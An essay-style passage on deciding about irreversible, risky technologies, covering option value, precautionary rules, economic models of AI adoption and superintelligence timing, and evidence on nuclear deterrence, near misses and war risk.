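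The record is also biased towards failures of restraint, because ideas that everyone dropped leave little trace. In 1954 Teller's laboratory proposed a hydrogen bomb of 10,000 megatons, a thousand times as powerful as Mike. Nothing in physics ruled it out, as Oppenheimer's committee had said. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, released about 50 megatons, and both superpowers then moved to smaller warheads because these were more useful. No government built the 10,000-megaton bomb, even without a treaty against it, because none could think of a use for it.

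## What irreversibility does to the calculation

People who can't agree to refuse an invention may still agree to postpone it. York's reconstruction of the hydrogen bomb debate suggests that waiting would have done the United States little harm, but in other cases waiting can do more harm or achieve nothing. Since the 1970s, economists have been working out when it's better to postpone a decision that nobody can reverse. Their answer depends largely on what people would learn in the meantime.

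### Waiting to find out

A government can dam a wild valley next year if it leaves the valley alone now, but it can't get the valley back once the water has risen. Leaving it alone therefore has an *option value*, which is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) established the idea independently. Economists often call the papers' version "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it arises only when people are uncertain, the action is irreversible and they have a chance to learn more.

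Suppose a new technology has a 90 per cent chance of being benign, in which case it brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. It has a 10 per cent chance of being malign, in which case it does harm of 6 in each period. Nobody knows at the start which it is. The expected gain from using it for one period is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.3, so someone who looks only at the average will adopt it at once.

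| Plan | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, can withdraw later | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Adopt now, cannot withdraw | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Wait, and learn which kind it is | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If people can withdraw the technology, they should try it, because they will keep it in the second period only if it is benign. If they can't withdraw it, they do better to wait until they know whether it is benign. They give up the first period's 0.3 but never suffer the harm. But if they learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble one period later, so they do better to adopt at once. The harm is equally bad and equally likely in all four plans.

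Ben Bernanke argued in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. Here, delay loses 0.3 and the information is worth 0.6. If a period of study had only some chance of exposing a malign technology, the information would be worth 0.6 multiplied by that chance, so waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance were better than even. A moratorium during which nobody studies the technology or makes it safer only gives up benefits, unless the technology's expected value was negative to begin with. In that case, the negative expected value is enough reason to refuse it, without an argument from option value.

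The example describes lock-in, but irreversible harm has the same effect. Closing a laboratory doesn't stop a germ that has already escaped from killing people, so a technology that people can withdraw may still belong in the second row of the table. Permanent knowledge alone doesn't put a technology in that row. Chemists still know how to make thalidomide, but doctors were able to stop giving it to pregnant women.

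The hydrogen bomb fits the third row fairly well. A successful test would show the world that the weapon was possible, and nobody could undo that. The United States could have learned by waiting whether the Soviet Union was going to build one. Truman seems to have treated waiting as if it meant never building the weapon.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed the land. Hanemann (1985) called this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption is reasonable for a forest, which botanists can study without felling it, but much less obvious for a machine that nobody has used yet.

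### How annual risk adds up

Some technologies remain dangerous for as long as people keep them. *Annual risk* is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the annual risk stays at 1 per cent, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If it stays at 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 90 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, a president who serves for four years has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office before a catastrophe happens, so each government can find the risk tolerable during its own term even though the risk over a century is intolerable.

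The outlook is much better if the risk keeps falling. Suppose it starts at 1 per cent a year and falls smoothly by half every 20 years. The annual risks then add up to a finite total, however long people keep the technology:

0.01 × 20 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 0.29

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.29), or about 75 per cent. (If the risk stayed level for 20 years at a time and then halved, the chance would be about 67 per cent.) Half of the 0.29 total comes in the first 20 years, so safety measures are worth far more early than late.

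A falling risk can still add up to certain disaster if it falls too slowly. Suppose the annual risk *t* years from now is 1/(100 + *t*). It also starts at 1 per cent, and it halves after a century. But the chance of surviving *T* years is 100/(100 + *T*), which is 50 per cent after a century, 10 per cent after 900 years and eventually close to zero. A single round of reforms is therefore not enough to make a dangerous technology safe to keep indefinitely, because people have to continue reducing the risk, and do so quickly enough.

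### Rules for when nobody knows the odds

Because reliable probabilities are missing for the catastrophes that matter most, several writers have proposed rules that rely less on the odds.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that when forecasts about a powerful technology disagree, people should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. He thought modern technology takes such huge steps that it leaves no room for mistakes, unlike evolution, which takes small ones. He also held that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity, and that people may run great risks to escape a great evil but not to improve a life that is already bearable. But refusing a technology can have a bad forecast too. In 1942 the Manhattan Project scientists feared a Nazi bomb and could also have feared a world full of bombs, and Jonas's rule gives little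 help in choosing between those fears.

Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when such caution is reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under three conditions that he takes from John Rawls:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
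- The other options could turn out unacceptably badly.

Gardiner adds that the feared outcome has to be realistic, since otherwise people could use any wild story to block any action. Mirror bacteria come close to meeting all these conditions, because nobody knows the odds, the benefits look small and the worst outcome is terrible. AI is harder to judge, because people disagree about the second condition, which is that the possible gains matter little. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and slow ageing cares a great deal about those gains, and so has no special reason to use maximin.

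Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that a gambler who stakes everything in every round will eventually lose it all, however good the odds, and can't keep playing. They conclude that people shouldn't weigh a risk of global ruin against benefits, and should forbid an action that carries one unless they are nearly certain it is safe. They apply this only to harm that can spread worldwide, so they would accept nuclear power on a small scale, because a reactor accident stays fairly local, but would forbid genetically modified crops.

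Their arithmetic is correct for a constant risk, but a one-off risk, or one that falls quickly enough, doesn't build up to certainty. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also creates a difficulty, because a ban can carry a tiny chance of ruin too, perhaps by leaving the world without a crop or vaccine it later needs. Taleb and his co-authors have to decide which risks are serious enough to count, and their choice of genetically modified crops is doubtful. Major scientific reviews have found the crops now on sale no riskier to eat than conventional ones.

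In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle would forbid everything, including inaction, because every course carries some risk. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while regulators study a drug that might have helped. Money spent on equipment with a single use, such as the OECD's example of a fishing fleet, can be hard to recover too. In the two-period example, waiting and learning beats adopting by 0.3, so adopting would be better if delay did more than 0.3 of additional permanent harm. Sunstein still accepts that people should pay something to keep their options open when harm is irreversible and they expect to learn more.

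A rule that considers only the dangers of acting is no use. But two losses can both be permanent and still differ enormously in size. People who die while a technology is delayed cannot be brought back, but the survivors can still adopt it. Extinction would leave no one to adopt it, so anyone comparing the two losses has to put a value on what each would destroy.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones tried to make that comparison for AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for every year it runs. He then asks how long we should run it. In his simplest model, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption from then on.

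His solution is to run the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/*δ* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the annual risk. With his figures, that ratio is 10. American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them compared with extra spending, and once it is worth ten years' consumption, they have too much to lose and should stop.

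How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility. In the first case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit (logarithmic utility). Consumption would then have to rise 55-fold before a year of life was worth ten years' spending. That takes 40 years, by which time the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. The planner in Jones's model accepts this one-in-three chance of extinction because well-being rises from 6 to 10 on the model's scale, and 67 per cent of 10 is more than 6.

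Suppose extra money loses its value faster, so that well-being has a ceiling. Economists measure this with a number called gamma, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. If gamma is 2, well-being starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. The planner then stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the risk has reached 4 per cent. If gamma is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, at a risk of 2 per cent.

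The answer also depends heavily on the risk itself. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the target ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whichever curve applies. Jones admits that both risk figures are "completely made up".

In a second model, Jones asks what one-off risk of extinction would be worth taking for immediate infinite consumption. With logarithmic utility, the planner should accept any risk short of certain death, a result Jones finds unappealing. With gamma at 2, the highest acceptable risk is 7.1 per cent. Infinite consumption would raise well-being from 6 to at most 7, which would justify a risk of about one in seven, but ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain without the AI, so the acceptable risk falls by half.

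Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more than wealth does. With gamma at 2 and 10 per cent growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent if AI also cuts the annual death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Extra money matters less as people get richer, but an extra year of life offsets a risk of death directly. Surprisingly, the acceptable risk rises further, to above 90 per cent, when Jones discounts future welfare less, because every later generation would also enjoy longer lives.

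That last figure is a poor guide to policy. Jones's second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, and he acknowledges that delay may be better if it makes AI safer. A planner who cares equally about all generations loses little if longer lives arrive 50 years later, and the delay may prevent extinction. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the death of a random 10 per cent of the population, though most people would think it much worse.

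The bounded curves still seem more believable than the logarithmic one, because people who already live comfortably would probably not accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. A single planner's answer does not show how people might disagree, though. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth and might accept more risk than rich people would.

### Gradual adoption and learning by use

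Jones's planner learns nothing while the AI runs. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add learning and let society adopt a technology in one sector of the economy at a time. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and some sectors that have already adopted it will then be unable to go back.

In the model's main illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it, and the harm in each is between one and five times what the sector produces. Society becomes more optimistic with every year that passes without a disaster. By the model's equation, the probability that one still lies ahead falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and 3 per cent after 40. The best plan is to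 start with the sectors where the technology could do least harm and add others as confidence grows. If output grows by 2.6 per cent a year with the new technology, against 2 per cent with the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the technology lets output grow by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay matters less. The result holds only for large harms. If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

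Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because some of the harm they cause falls on others. A government could tax use of the technology in each sector by the expected harm to others, but it would need detailed knowledge to set the rates. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some such rule is always better than no regulation, though officials would still have to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

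These conclusions depend on society learning at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and thinks it is often unrealistic. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a test but change how people behave once millions use it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a case where people discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

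If people can withdraw a technology after adopting it, the chance to learn by using it is a reason to adopt it sooner. In the earlier two-period example, people who learn nothing from use should adopt the technology only if the chance that it is malign is below one in seven. If a full period of use reveals for certain whether it is malign, it is worth trying at any chance up to one in four, because they lose at most one period before they stop.

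If people can't withdraw the technology, it is usually best to adopt it only partially at first. In Gans's set-up, without discounting the second period, the best plan for the same example is to start with about three-quarters of the economy. That is worth about 0.64, slightly more than adopting it everywhere (0.6) and much more than waiting (0.3), from which people now learn nothing. If using the technology in 1 per cent of the economy were sure to reveal any harm, starting with that small trial would be worth almost 0.9, nearly as much as if people could learn by waiting. Gans also finds that a moderate pessimist who would otherwise refuse the technology may have a reason to try a little of it.

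His argument is convincing for harms that appear gradually and leave people able to respond. He has in mind lost jobs, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, and says that much of the recent concern about AI is about these familiar harms. The argument works badly for an invention whose first serious failure could leave nobody able to learn from it. Even a small outdoor trial of a mirror bacterium would be reckless. Learning by use is safe only if early failures are smaller than later ones and similar enough to warn of them.

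Gans adds that governments should keep alternative designs available, because discovering harm does little good if people have nothing else to switch to. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs led engineers to settle on particular reactor designs even though others might have been safer or more efficient.

### Growing out of danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later revised with Philip Trammell, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about speed. In his model, as Jones summarizes it, the risk of extinction rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. Humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing that. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they shift money towards safety. The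 risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

In the revised version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell give two reasons why faster progress may make survival more likely, even if it raises the risk for a while. Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage, which is also why Tabarrok wanted antidotes sooner. It also makes people richer sooner, so they are more willing to pay for safety.

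The first reason works only if the danger comes from each year spent with a technology. If it comes from the act of inventing, faster progress doesn't reduce it. Ten inventions that each carry a 3 per cent risk of immediate catastrophe carry a total risk of about 26 per cent, whether they take ten years or a thousand. Fast progress could even increase the risk by leaving less time to check each invention.

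The second reason depends on governments spending their wealth sensibly. The Cold War is a discouraging example, because the nuclear powers grew much richer after 1950 and spent some of the money on tens of thousands of warheads. Each side thought this spending made it safer, but much of it made the other side less safe. Aschenbrenner and Trammell show what a rich and well-coordinated world would do, but rival states may behave quite differently.

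### The timing of superintelligence

Bostrom, whose urn of inventions is a warning about technology, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) for fairly quick development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk an operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to be able to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people now alive.

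His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability *x* therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

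A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting until superintelligence is safer, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall over time. The full tables in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these recommended delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
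| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the first column are shares of the remaining risk. If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth in a year, waiting that year lowers it by two percentage points. About one person in 40 dies during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting also loses about 2 per cent of the population. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay in the model is short. If the risk falls very slowly, waiting reduces it too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The wait is also short if the risk falls very fast, because it is soon low enough to launch.

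Even in a version of the model that allows for some risk aversion, the recommended launch carries a roughly one in five chance of killing everyone if the risk starts at 20 per cent or more and falls by a tenth each year. Discounting the future lengthens the recommended delay when the benefit is longer lives. A 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent annually justifies no delay without discounting, but it justifies waiting 29 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year.

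Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once engineers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down as they use up the easy improvements. So in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests during the pause have option value, because the decision to launch can depend on the results. In one scenario the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another they shorten the wait by two years and slightly increase the risk. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

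The biggest assumption in Bostrom's models is that only living people count. He leaves the alternative for later work, and warns in the online version that the models omit important factors in deciding what would be best overall. If future people also count, the answer can be completely different. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about whose lives count.

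The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A heart patient accepts a risk to his own life, whereas the people who launch superintelligence would accept it for everyone, including those who would rather have their 40 years. The mathematician Olle Häggström, for example, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58, that the AI race threatens his chance of reaching 65, and that he finds arguments for accelerating it "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's use of an average hides people like him, just as Jones's use of a planner hides the difference between rich and poor.

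Bostrom acknowledges that, even for people now alive, the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. Suppose doctors became confident that, without superintelligence, deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years. He calculates that waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then expose people to no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does today. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

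## Whether the atomic bomb has made the world worse so far

People have lived with the atomic bomb for 81 years, so there is some evidence about its effects, whereas Jones had to make up his risk figures for AI because nobody has experience with the technology he was modelling. No country has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki, and the great powers have not fought another war on the scale of the two world wars, which together killed about 100 million people. The bomb may have caused that peace or merely coincided with it. If it did keep the peace, it did so by exposing everyone to the risk of nuclear war, and a fair assessment has to include that risk even though the war hasn't happened.

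### Why the bomb might keep the peace

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known argument for the bomb in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). Governments often start wars because they expect to win without losing too much, and they are often wrong. Waltz thought this mistake was much harder to make about a nuclear war, because leaders don't have to be wise or well informed to see that even a few warheads would do more damage than a conquest could be worth. He therefore expected new nuclear states to become cautious too, and he welcomed a gradual spread of the weapons.

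The historian John Lewis Gaddis made a broader case in *The Long Peace* (1986). He listed more than a dozen crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, over Berlin, Korea, Cuba and other places, that might well have led to a great-power war in an earlier century. He gave several reasons why they didn't, including that rivalry between two powers is simpler to manage than rivalry among five, and that satellites let each side see what the other was doing. But he thought fear of nuclear war did most to make leaders cautious. Defenders of deterrence sometimes call this the crystal ball effect. If the governments of 1914 had foreseen the Europe of 1918, they would probably have held back, and Cold War leaders could see quite clearly what a nuclear war would bring.

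Deterrence is only reliable if a country can still retaliate after an enemy attacks it. Strategists call the weapons that would survive such an attack a secure second-strike force. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, explains why the size of an arsenal is a poor measure of that force. Deterrence depends on the warheads that would reach their targets, so planners have to subtract from the total those in storage, those that are neither ready to launch nor safe from attack, those the enemy would destroy, and those that would malfunction or that defences would stop. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted the remaining warheads to be enough to kill a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Some analysts now think an arsenal of a few hundred warheads would be enough for deterrence.

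A secure second-strike force removes most of the temptation to strike first, but it may also make rivals readier to fight with conventional weapons, because they are confident that the war will not turn nuclear. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. If that is right, states can't get the bomb's full benefit in preventing conventional war without accepting a greater risk of nuclear war.

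### Testing the nuclear peace

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, tested these ideas on data about pairs of states. He found that war was much less likely when both states had nuclear weapons. When only one had them, disputes and wars were more likely than usual.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that earlier work implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight. That drop is suspiciously steep, and in a blog post about their re-analysis, Bell and Miller (2013) blame a computational error for an overestimate of that order. Implausibly large numbers often appear in this kind of regression when one group in the data contains no wars, because nothing in the data limits how far the software increases the estimated effect.

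Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. Nuclear states have reasons besides the bomb to avoid fighting each other. Most are far apart, and even a conventional war between great powers would be very destructive. Bell and Miller also found little sign of the stability–instability paradox after accounting for how often two states had clashed before they had the bomb. They did find that nuclear states got into more minor conflicts with non-nuclear states, apparently because a country with the bomb takes an interest in more of the world. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, argues that this result depends on questionable statistical choices.

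A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the bomb has no effect. Nine nuclear states make only 36 pairs, and many of those, such as Britain and France, have no dispute they would fight over. The evidence therefore comes from a few rivalries, and a single conflict can change the result. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil in Kashmir, and the fighting killed roughly a thousand soldiers. Gerchicoff counts this as a success for deterrence because both sides were careful to keep the war small. But a critic can point out that it was still a war between two nuclear states, which is hard to explain under Waltz's argument.

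Studies of smaller conflicts suggest that the bomb affects how states fight more than how often they have disputes. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that the opponents of nuclear states were slower to use violence, though the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. The superpowers supplied opposite sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan, where millions of people died. If fear of nuclear war moved some of their rivalry into poorer countries, those deaths are part of the harm the bomb has done.

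### How long a peace has to last

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the peace since 1945 is unusual enough to need an explanation. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he concluded that the likelihood of a large war may not have changed in 200 years. He described the test in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). It covers the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which a quarter of them did. There were 19 large wars up to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

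Clauset then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the wars' real starting dates but drawing each war's size at random from the historical record, so that the odds of a large war never changed. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003. The sizes of wars vary so much that long quiet periods turn up by chance. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about another 100 years before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck, though he told Nautilus that a model with more information about who fought whom, and why, might make that possible sooner.

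His simulations also imply a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years. At that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one is e^(−81/161), or about 60 per cent, so the absence of a third world war is not surprising even if the bomb did nothing to prevent one. But the test was unlikely to detect an effect of the bomb, because Waltz's theory predicts peace between nuclear states, whereas Clauset counts all wars between countries, including those in which neither side had the bomb. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a large war by his definition, and Russia's nuclear arsenal has probably both protected Russia and discouraged NATO from joining in.

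The Pentagon has made the record look much clearer than it is. A graph in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review showed deaths in war, as a share of world population, falling to their lowest level since 1600 after nuclear weapons appeared. Scouras and two colleagues could not reproduce the graph, which joined incompatible databases and grouped the years into periods of different lengths. When they redrew it year by year, deaths after 1945 looked much like those in many earlier quiet periods, which also tended to follow major wars.

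The American political scientist John Mueller accepts that the great powers have been at peace but thinks the bomb had almost nothing to do with it. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argued that the Second World War had already shown everyone how terrible a modern war would be. He added that the United States and the Soviet Union had both come out of it with most of what they wanted, and that Soviet leaders preferred to spread communism by supporting revolutions. Mueller compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor, which is less bad but which someone content with life still won't do.

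Mueller is right that the superpowers had little reason to attack each other in most years. His argument is weaker for crises, when leaders might have thought a limited war worth the risk. Robert Jervis replied that a country can hope to win a conventional war and escape the worst of it, as the United States did in 1945, while neither side could hope for that in a nuclear war. People in 1939 also remembered how terrible the previous war had been, but that didn't prevent another. The bomb probably made the great powers more cautious, but nobody has shown how many wars it prevented, if any.

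### What the bomb has already cost

Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Scouras credits the bombings with helping to end the war and so saving people who would have died in an invasion of Japan. Historians disagree about this, because the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan two days after Hiroshima, and Japan might have surrendered without the bombs.

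Nuclear tests may have killed more people than the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. Governments set off more than 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns against the weapons, estimated that the fallout would eventually cause about 2.4 million fatal cancers, many of them spread over thousands of years. The estimate assumes that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, even at tiny doses. The true figure could be far lower, and nobody can identify most of the victims.

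A Brookings Institution study put American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 prices. The nine nuclear states together spent about $100 billion in 2024, according to a campaign group. Without the bomb, governments would probably have bought more tanks and aircraft, so not all of this is a net cost. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than an army to match the Soviet one.

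### Two near misses

In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba. The Americans didn't know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October US Navy ships found one of the submarines, *B-59*, and dropped practice depth charges, which are too weak to sink a submarine, to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow what this signal meant, but the message apparently never reached the crew. They had lost radio contact, the batteries were nearly flat, and the air inside was foul and extremely hot.

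According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on the Soviet submarine *B-59*, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine group who happened to be on board, helped to calm him down, and the submarine surfaced among the American ships. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger after *B-59* had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired past it. A captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight back. Other Soviet submarine commanders doubted that Savitsky gave the order Orlov described, and accounts differ about whose consent he needed. The evidence does not firmly support the popular version, in which Arkhipov cast the only vote against launching.

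The other incident began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. At a command centre near Moscow, a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real before ground radar could confirm it. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he already distrusted the new system, so he reported that the alarm was false. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

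Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, called this the closest the two countries had come to an accidental nuclear war. Sceptics answer that Petrov couldn't order a launch. His superiors would have wondered why there were only five missiles, and they could have waited for the radar, which would have shown nothing. The sceptics are probably right that one wrong report would not have been enough to start a war. But the Soviet leaders were old, ill and afraid of a surprise attack, and if they had believed the warning, they would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

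The people in charge disagreed just as widely about the missile crisis. According to Scouras, Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. Neither man knew about the *B-59* incident when he made his estimate. Scouras thinks either figure is defensible, depending on how one interprets such incidents.

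The fact that somebody stopped every one of these incidents is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than an optimist might think, because we could have the same record even if each incident had carried a serious risk of war. If there were ten such incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all ten without a war would be about 60 per cent.

### Estimates of the risk

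The largest survey of expert opinion is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 401 members of the American public how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

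| Group | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts | Median as annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

(The last column spreads the median evenly over 21 years.)

The experts disagreed among themselves even more than they did, as a group, with the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5 per cent or more, which is about 1 per cent a year. Those who gave high figures pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons and the weakening of arms control. Those who gave low figures argued that deterrence had worked since 1945 and that most leaders are rational. The superforecasters have the better record, but it comes from questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. Most of the participants lived in the United States,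 Western Europe or South Asia, and very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

Earlier surveys produced higher probabilities for less destructive events. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20 per cent. No attack took place, which is consistent with that estimate, since events with a 20 per cent chance usually don't happen. But Scouras points out that the answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, so most of the experts must have been far from the true probability.

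Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer better known for his work on cryptography, tried in 2008 to build an estimate from its parts. He counted three events in about 50 years that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, or 6 per cent a year. One of the three did lead to such a crisis. He guessed that a crisis of that kind has between a 10 and a 50 per cent chance of ending in the use of a nuclear weapon:

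0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.002 to 0.01

The risk of nuclear use from this cause alone is therefore between 0.2 and 1 per cent a year. Hellman then guessed that any use has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of growing into full-scale war, which makes the annual risk of such a war between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. His method lets critics see what to dispute. They can object that the figure of one in three is based on a single crisis, or that the hotline and other changes since 1962 have made the next one less dangerous.

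### What a nuclear war would do

The fire and blast of a nuclear war would kill a great many people, but the smoke might kill more. If burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, the soot would block sunlight for years. Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) put different amounts of soot into a climate model, used the resulting weather to estimate harvests and fish catches, and worked out how many people each country could still feed if international food trade stopped.

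In the smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, which kill 27 million people directly and leave about 250 million more without food by the end of the second year. In a much larger war between the same countries, more than 2 billion people starve. A war between the United States and Russia kills 360 million people directly and leaves more than 5 billion without food.

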